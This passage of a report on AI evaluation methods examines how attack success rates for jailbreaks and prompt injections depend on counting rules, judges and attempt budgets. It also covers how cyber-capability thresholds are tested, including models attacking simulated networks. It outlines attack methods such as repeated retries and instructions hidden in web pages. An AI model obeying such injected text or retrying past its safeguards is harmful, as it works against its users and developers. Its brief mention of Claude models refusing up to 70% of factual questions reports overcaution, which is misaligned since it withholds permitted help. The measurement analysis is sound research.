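| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |

UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

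A tight token limit is unlikely to explain open models' lag on the short tasks. UK AISI first gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. UK AISI acknowledges its setup probably still underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't tune anything specifically for them.

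UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from later in July, gives no lag in months. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, so its uncertainty interval is wider than other models'. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on a benchmark of the same name. Using that score instead would increase Kimi K3's lead from 8 points to 10.6.

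In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap in cybersecurity had "broadly held". The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks, the model matched a Claude model released in June. The lag is four months if measured to Kimi's release, or five if measured to the release of its weights, when anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

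## Attack success rates

An attack success rate measures how often someone can get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent, so lower rates are better. Most of the benchmarks described so far measure what a model can do for a user who wants its help. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who might want instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads them may obey them instead of its user. Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

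An attack success rate depends on a set of harmful goals, a rule for counting attempts, and a judge that decides whether the attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, the rate is usually the share of goals the attacker achieves rather than the share of attacks that succeed. One success in many attempts may be enough to achieve a goal.

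Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate is 5% if the evaluator counts successful attempts. If the evaluator instead counts goals achieved at least once, the rate could be anywhere from 5%, when all the successes fall on the same five goals, to 50%, when each falls on a different goal.

### One response against the best of 392

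In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and reported a success rate of 89% on the open model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older jailbreak, GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were measured differently. For Generation Exploitation, Huang's team collected 392 responses to each harmful request (eight under each of 49 sampling settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For GCG, they collected one response per request.

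With 392 attempts, even a weak attack looks strong, because a 1% chance of success per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but the 58-point gap doesn't establish that. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses per request at every setting. The average chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a small chance per attempt can become a large chance of at least one success. For example, if two requests have success chances of 40%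 and 0%, their average is 20% for one attempt and 50% for 49. If the chances are 35% and 5%, the average is still 20% for one attempt but 96% for 49.

Retrying can produce a high success rate without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues reached 88% on the same requests and model, with about 50 attempts. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the five-point difference means little.

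Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at an ordinary temperature in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. With one attempt at each of 50 unmodified requests, Llama 2 7B never gave a response that their judges counted as harmful. With 100 attempts at each, a language-model judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests, and an informal manual check found one for about 42%.

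### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities being estimated be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response also fails it.

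The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures what it is meant to measure. A comparison can fail this condition even if both models face the same goals, number of attempts and judge.

One cause is that some of the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category. A model that answers such requests may simply be helpful. The 83% for unmodified requests has the same weakness because it comes from the same set.

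Evaluators also change the rate when they remove goals. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.2 system card that it dropped the StrongREJECT examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. This makes the test better at distinguishing between models but also raises their failure rates, just as dropping easy tasks from Terminal-Bench lowers scores.

### How an imperfect judge creates a gap

Let α be the true chance that an attack succeeds. A judge can record a success in two ways. The attack may really have worked, and the judge recognised it. The chance of recognising a real success is the judge's true positive rate, TPR. Or the attack may have failed and the judge raised a false alarm, which happens at its false positive rate, FPR. Adding the two cases gives

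expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, with α = 0.5, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected attack success rates still differ, at 46% and 60%. Only the error rates in the table, which assumes 100 attacks on each system, are consistent with these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
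| Attacks that really worked | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, recorded as successes | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Attacks that really failed | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, recorded as successes | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more real successes against System A and raises more false alarms about System B. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so reporting that accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. An evaluator who knows both error rates for each system can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

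α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, or 0.5. But to estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses from each system. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report how well a judge performs on each model.

False positives matter most for safe models. If attacks on both systems actually succeeded 1% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the reported rates would be about 17% and 31%. Repeated attempts make this worse, because even a judge with a 1% false positive rate would record at least one success in 100 failed attempts 63% of the time, if its errors were independent.

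Judges' error rates vary between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. Some attacks also tend to produce confused responses that judges wrongly count as successes.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the judge can matter. They tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second method uses a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third asks the language model Qwen3-30B to rate how specific and convincing the response is. These are the average rates for four of the attacks:

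| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource language attack ranks first of the eight with keyword matching and last with Qwen3-30B. Keyword matching is clearly wrong in many of these cases. The researchers read 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier gives a much higher rate than Qwen3-30B for some attacks and a much lower one for others, so these two methods differ in more than strictness.

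The choice of judge can also create or hide a gap between models. For an attack based on rewriting, keyword matching gives success rates of 98% against Vicuna and 100% against Qwen3-8B, while using Qwen3-30B as the judge gives 64% and 4%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure the judge's error rates for each model, so the 60-point gap may be partly due to judging errors. Averaged over all the attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable model by all three judging methods.

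### Rankings that change with the budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compares 11 jailbreaks under the same budget of target calls (responses from the model under attack). It argues that target calls are the best common unit because every attack needs them, anyone can count them, and companies limit them through usage quotas and account bans. Computation is harder to compare because outsiders don't know how much a closed model uses.

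On Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP attack achieved 60.5% of 200 harmful goals within five calls, while Best-of-N, another attack, achieved 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's lead at five calls is too large to be due to chance. Best-of-N's lead at 100 is less certain, but TAP's advantage had clearly disappeared. Comparing TAP's result after five calls with Best-of-N's after 100 would give Best-of-N a lead of 35.5 points.

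A shared budget still omits some of the work an attack requires. The most successful attack, ReNeLLM, had an average success rate of 98.7% across five models and needed only 3.9 calls to the target model per goal, but it made many more calls to a second model that prepared the attack.

In He and colleagues' results, the gap between two models also depends on the attack. The attacks in the first three rows of this table can use up to 100 calls, while CipherChat uses five fixed templates.

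| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 41.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 6.5 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 1.0 |
| CipherChat | 84.5% | 96.0% | −11.5 |

GPT-4o looks much safer than Llama in the first row and less safe in the last. A developer who tested only one attack could honestly report either result.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the budget. When rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one, rewriting had the higher success rate on Vicuna, 64% to 32%. When both could generate up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The team ran each complete test only once, but differences of 32 and 50 points on 50 requests are too large to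 dismiss as noise.

Tests also differ in what they count as one attempt, which can be a single message or a whole conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that these two kinds of test rank closed models differently.

### Different metrics in developers' safety reports

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a benchmark of prompt injections by the security company Gray Swan. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives the figures from the chart, all for models in their thinking modes:

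| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate in every column. But if one report gave Opus 4.5's rate for ten attempts and another gave GPT-5.1's rate for one attempt, Opus would look nearly three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.1. As with pass@k, the rates for more attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

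VentureBeat soon mislabeled these figures as Opus 4.5's results "in coding environments". Anthropic had run a separate coding test, in which attacks on the model with extended thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. VentureBeat's table also put the 4.7% in the same row as an 89% figure for GPT-5, which came from outside testers using other methods. VentureBeat did warn that the companies' methods make direct comparison difficult.

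By the summer of 2026, Claude models were doing so well on Gray Swan's benchmark that Anthropic stopped using it. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now report the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts:

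| | Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

These rates are much more comparable, but they still don't establish that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Sol's rate is 7 points higher in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's larger set of attacks may be harder to resist. However, OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards. That difference would favor Astra. Anthropic also warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because the competition that produced the attacks included that model. Participants could look for attacks that worked on it specifically.

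OpenAI uses other metrics in its own tests. For jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, it reports how often a model resists all n attempts, which is all-k success from the defender's side. For prompt injections, it reports the share of individual queries on which the model resists the attack. This rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, equivalent to attack success rates of 3.77% and 0.21%. Comparing Astra's 0.21% with Opus 5's 2.0% would misleadingly make Astra look almost ten times as robust, because the first figure is an average over single queries and the second allows 15 attempts.

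The two companies' tests rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. The single-query rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's test, average rate | IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The counting rule could contribute to this reversal if Sol's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios and Luna's are spread over many. The attacks also differ, which may matter more.

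For some tests, Anthropic now reports success rates both per attempt and per scenario. In its coding test of Opus 5 with thinking, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) had at least one success in 200 attempts. The choice of measure can affect whether a safeguard seems to work. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11, though both changes are small enough to be noise.

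Attack success rates from one company's successive reports can also mislead. Opus 4.5's rate was 10.0% and Opus 5's was 32.5%, both in coding tests that allowed 200 attempts and used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. The published figures can't show whether this roughly threefold increase comes from a weaker model or a stronger attacker, because Shade is designed to keep improving and no model appears in both tests.

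Attack success rates also depend on which attacks the denominator includes. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered. A model that browses poorly might never reach the page with the hidden instructions, so counting every planned attack would make it look safer than it is.

Google publishes less for outsiders to compare. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that additional training had lowered Gemini's attack success rate, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a programme that continually tests Gemini with attacks that adapt to its defences. But when VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in mid-2026, it found no prompt-injection results in those for Gemini 3.x. Buyers who want an attack success rate for Gemini 3.x may therefore have to rely on a test run by one of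 Google's competitors.

### Choosing the number of attempts

The right number of attempts to measure depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who puts hidden instructions on a public web page may reach many agents once each, so the single-attempt rate is the most useful measure of that threat. If a million agents read the page, it would compromise about 2,000 of them at Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% on the IPI benchmark, and about 31,000 at Sol's rate of 3.1%. These numbers are probably too high for an ordinary attacker, because the benchmark contains attacks chosen because they work on many models.

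A user trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot can try again, but the company may notice and close the account. The relevant number is how many attempts the user gets before that happens, including attempts from new accounts. He and colleagues used a budget of 20 calls when they tested newer commercial models. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely this budget matches actual enforcement.

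Success within hundreds of attempts is a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker with one valuable target. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. That is a fair point about attacks on a live system, but an attacker who can rent the same model may be able to practise hundreds of times on a similar setup and use only the best attack on the real target.

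The attempts in a test should also resemble a real attacker's. Repeating a known attack 200 times is a weaker test than 200 attempts by an attacker that learns from each failure. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. In its computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted all 200 attempts in every scenario, so Anthropic planned stronger attacks.

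Repeated attacks are hardest to limit on open-weight models because anyone can run them privately, where no company can count the attempts or close the account. Only the attacker's patience and computing budget limit the number of attempts. A low single-attempt success rate therefore offers little reassurance about such a model if the rate keeps rising over hundreds of attempts.

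## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Besides attack success rates, developers and government institutes measure how much harm a model could help someone do, usually with safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide its abilities. They compare the results with risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has promised stronger precautions.

OpenAI's policy on capability thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, lists two ways for a model to reach Critical, the highest level in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The definition covers what a model "can" do but includes no success rate or number of attempts, so evaluators have to decide what score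 would be convincing evidence.

Nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, so biology evaluators have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory procedures. They must then judge what a given score implies about the real task.

### The costs of a miss and a false alarm

The harm from missing a dangerous capability can be permanent, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. A false alarm costs money and keeps useful tools from people who need them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first. If the model hadn't been so capable, other defenders would have waited unnecessarily.

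Let q be the chance, given the test results, that a model has the capability. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, precautions are worthwhile when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once q exceeds 5%. OpenAI's first decision about Astra followed this kind of reasoning. Preliminary tests did not show that Astra had reached the Critical level, but OpenAI could not "rule out" that it had, so it scaled up its testing of safeguards. At the launch in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra did meet the threshold.

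Missing a dangerous capability does more harm than a false alarm, so protocol faults that lower a score, such as a tight token budget, are usually worse than faults that raise it. But a protocol that puts every model over the threshold is useless because it can't show which models need the precautions.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% on a set of hacking tasks, but doesn't say how many attempts the model gets at each task. Its new model has an 8% chance of solving each task on any one attempt.

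| Metric | Calculation | Score | Crosses 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.08 | 8% | No |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.92⁵ | 34% | No |
| pass@9 | 1 − 0.92⁹ | 53% | Yes |
| pass@10 | 1 − 0.92¹⁰ | 57% | Yes |

Now suppose a rival's model has a 12% chance of success per attempt, and the rival reports pass@1. The published scores are 57% for the weaker model and 12% for the stronger one, so only the weaker model gets the extra safeguards. With ten attempts, the stronger model would have scored 72%.

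These figures assume that every task is equally hard for the model; otherwise its pass@10 would be lower. Chance also affects the result when a test has only one task, as some expensive simulations do. A model with an 8% success rate has a 43% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Measuring success over many attempts makes sense for cyberattacks, because attackers can usually recognise a success and retry cheaply. At $50 per attempt and an 8% success rate, a success costs $625 on average. In biology, a novice might need weeks of laboratory work to discover that a model's instructions were wrong. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, therefore exaggerates the danger from that novice unless there is a way to identify the right answer without trial and error.

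### What current cyber tests count

Evaluators often use several counting rules for the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests models for cyber risk, gives an average success rate for one group of tests and the number of challenges solved at least once for another. UK AISI also estimates cyber time horizons, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes. These are some of the rules:

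| Test | Evaluator | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | OpenAI | Tasks solved on the first attempt, and within four |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | Irregular | Average success rate |
| Atomic Challenges (narrower tasks) | Irregular | Challenges solved at least once |
| The Last Ones (a simulated company network) | UK AISI | Complete attacks, and average steps completed |
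| Cyber time horizon | UK AISI | Length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, with 2.5 million tokens |

OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra's lead is 32.1 points with one attempt and 30.5 with four, so the number of attempts hardly affects the gap if it is the same for both models. Comparing Astra's first-attempt score with Sol's four-attempt score would shrink the lead to 19.3 points, and comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's first-attempt score would widen it to 43.3. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%, so Sol must have had almost no chance on many of the tasks it failed.

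Irregular found that Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and that Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges (91%) at least once. Because one success was enough to count an Atomic Challenge as solved, the gap between 59% and 91% doesn't show that Astra is more reliable at narrow tasks than at complete attacks.

Task sets also change. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version labelled June–August 2026. A rival's ExploitBench score could not be compared with either result unless its version were known.

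The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. If only complete attacks count, the scores are 30% and 0%. With partial credit for each step, they are 69% and 50%, which makes the advance look much less sudden.

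The models also had different numbers of attempts. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and five of up to 100 million. A model with a 10% chance of completing the attack at the full budget would succeed at least once 65% of the time in ten runs, but 41% of the time in five. The newer models therefore had a slightly better chance of being the first to complete the attack, though the difference in average steps suggests that Mythos Preview really was better.

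A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Three institutes test one model

Government institutes have studied these problems by testing the same models together. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran a pilot for what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the model itself couldn't explain any difference in their scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results:

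| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

For GSM8K, all three institutes used eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and Singapore and the US used the same examples. Singapore's initial error rate was still almost three times the US rate. The institutes shared their code and transcripts, and traced the differences to output limits and to how the software extracted answers. Correcting these problems reduced the range of scores from 6.5 points to 1.6.

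The SQuAD2.0 scores differ because the institutes deliberately put different amounts of work into their prompts. This benchmark includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and its F1 score gives partial credit. The UK and Singapore used basic instructions, while the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. Testers can find such a difference by sharing code, but they still have to decide how much refinement a test should include.

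The pilot's first finding was that small differences in method can have a large impact. The two benchmarks were nearly too easy for the model and had little to do with danger, but extraction and output limits matter just as much in a safety test.

### The agentic exercise

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In January 2026, it published its third joint exercise, on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

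For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, called E and F, on 40 hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 easier tasks from Intercode. Each model normally got ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Token limit raised from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
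| Two other prompts | No significant overall effect |
| Python or command-line tool removed | No significant overall effect, but far more tokens used |
| Temperature varied from 0.55 to 1.15 | Higher settings lowered one model's success rate |

These results seem to contradict the pilot, but the exercise had little power to detect modest effects. On Intercode, E scored 67.5% and F scored 56.5% with the standard prompt. Across all three prompts, E scored between 62.0% and 67.5% and F between 50.8% and 56.5%. If two institutes had each tested one of the models, using different prompts, they could have found E ahead by anywhere from 5.5 to 16.7 points.

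The number of attempts could have mattered far more. In ten attempts per task, F solved 57% of the Intercode tasks at least once but not every time, and E did so on 49%. An institute that counted tasks solved at least once (pass@10) would therefore score F 57 points higher than one that counted only tasks solved all ten times. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

The token results show why evaluators should test a budget before relying on it. E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit hardly helped because E mostly repeated unproductive approaches. F usually stopped long before the limit. More capable models may make better use of a larger budget, so the institutes recommend finding the point of diminishing returns with a comparable model.

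Removing the Python tool also raised token use on Intercode about 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F, as the models found workarounds. A token budget that was generous with the tool could therefore have seriously handicapped the models without it.

The report contradicts itself on temperature. Its detailed analysis finds that E did worse at high temperatures while F was barely affected, but its conclusions swap the two models. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the swapped version. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right, since it also explains F's result: F's other sampling settings already restricted how random its choices could be.

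Faulty environments are a bigger concern for threshold decisions. The models ran into problems such as missing files on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other means, but a model that fails partly because of a missing file may look safer than it is.

The fraud and leakage part, which covered nine languages, had a different scoring problem. Its headline pass rate was supposed to measure safe behaviour, but it also depended on the agent's competence. An agent that couldn't use its tools failed ordinary tasks, which lowered its safety score, but it could pass when it was too incompetent to carry out an attacker's hidden instruction. Canada's team suspected that such passes were why the models sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English. Two language models that judged the agents' behaviour also disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases.

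### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, and warned that the comparisons were not exactly like-for-like.

On OpenAI's version of the StrongREJECT jailbreak test, the Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI concluded that errors by the automatic grader caused most of this gap. The grader tended to accept blunt refusals but often marked a response as harmful when a model steered the user towards something legitimate. It made such errors more often with Claude. OpenAI's conclusion is more credible because it discounts an apparent advantage of its own models.

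The metric may have magnified those errors. The test had 60 questions with about 20 variations each, or about 1,200 attempts, and the score was the average safety of the worst tenth. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 5% of a perfectly safe model's responses as unsafe. If the worst tenth comes from all the attempts together, it contains 120 responses, including all 60 false alarms, so the model scores 50%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would score 90%. Two equally safe models could therefore score 40 points apart because the grader misjudged 5% of one model's responses and 1% of the other's.

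Refusals affected the tests of factual accuracy. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, and so made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered far more often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had a similar ratio of right to wrong answers, so the large difference in false statements came mostly from how often each model answered. In another test, about real people, a single wrong detail made a whole response count as a hallucination. This rule penalizes a model that writes a full biography more than one that gives only a birth date.

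Some tests probably favoured Claude. OpenAI replayed some adversarial conversations unchanged against Claude, though human testers had found them by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In a test where a mathematics tutor must not reveal the answer, OpenAI left out its developer message, an extra layer of instructions, because Claude had no equivalent. With that message, o3 scored above 98%. Leaving it out made the comparison more equal but less representative of how companies can use OpenAI's models.

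### What a rival would have to match on Zero Energy

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

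| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. Counting that run as a failure would lower the score to 92%. Leaving it out is reasonable as long as other models get the same treatment. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable under these conditions. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

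The conditions were unusual, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model had its cyber safeguards off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave it a head start. UK AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, and a mismatch in any of these conditions could create a false gap:

| Condition | GPT-6.2 Astra's test | How a different condition could affect a rival |
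|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | With safeguards on, refusals could look like a lack of skill |
| Defenders | None | Defenders could catch an attack that would otherwise succeed |
| Starting access | More than intended | After a correction, the rival would have more of the attack left to do |
| Model version | Pre-release | A released version might behave differently |

The extra access is the hardest condition to handle. If UK AISI corrects the error and a rival then succeeds in six of 12 runs, nobody will know how much of the 50-point gap comes from the extra access. Leaving the error in place would keep the comparison fair, but the test would remain easier than its designers intended.

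A time limit could also change the results. The two Astra models are tied at 100%, but at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs would have failed under a 24-hour limit.

UK AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They are good evidence for the part of the definition about attacking a hardened target from a general goal, although the network was simulated and the head start weakens the case somewhat. They are weaker evidence for the part about finding flaws in many real systems. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, are more relevant to that part. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones.

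### Best performance or a standard protocol

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. The best elicited score is more useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a determined attacker will also look for better prompts, better tools and larger budgets. That score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone else may find a better method.

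Best elicited scores are less suitable for ranking models because models rarely get equal tuning. OpenAI acknowledged that its deeper familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison with Claude difficult. In a danger test, this imbalance can make a company's own model look more dangerous than a rival's.

A standard protocol makes models easier to compare and helps show trends. UK AISI, for example, fixed the token limit at 2.5 million and the reliability level at 80% when it estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A limit of 2.5 million tokens barely lowered the measured performance of models E and F, while UK AISI's tests on The Last Ones allowed up to 100 million. But as models learn to use larger budgets, a fixed limit can increasingly understate what the best ones can do and make their lead over weaker models look smaller than it is.

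Safety tests should therefore report both scores where the cost allows, and base threshold decisions on the elicited score. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the cost of reporting both scores is small by comparison. Judging by the median cost, UK AISI could correct the setup error and run GPT-6.2 Astra another 12 times alongside the first rival for roughly $2,000 in model usage.

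## Reporting rules and checks that would prevent false gaps

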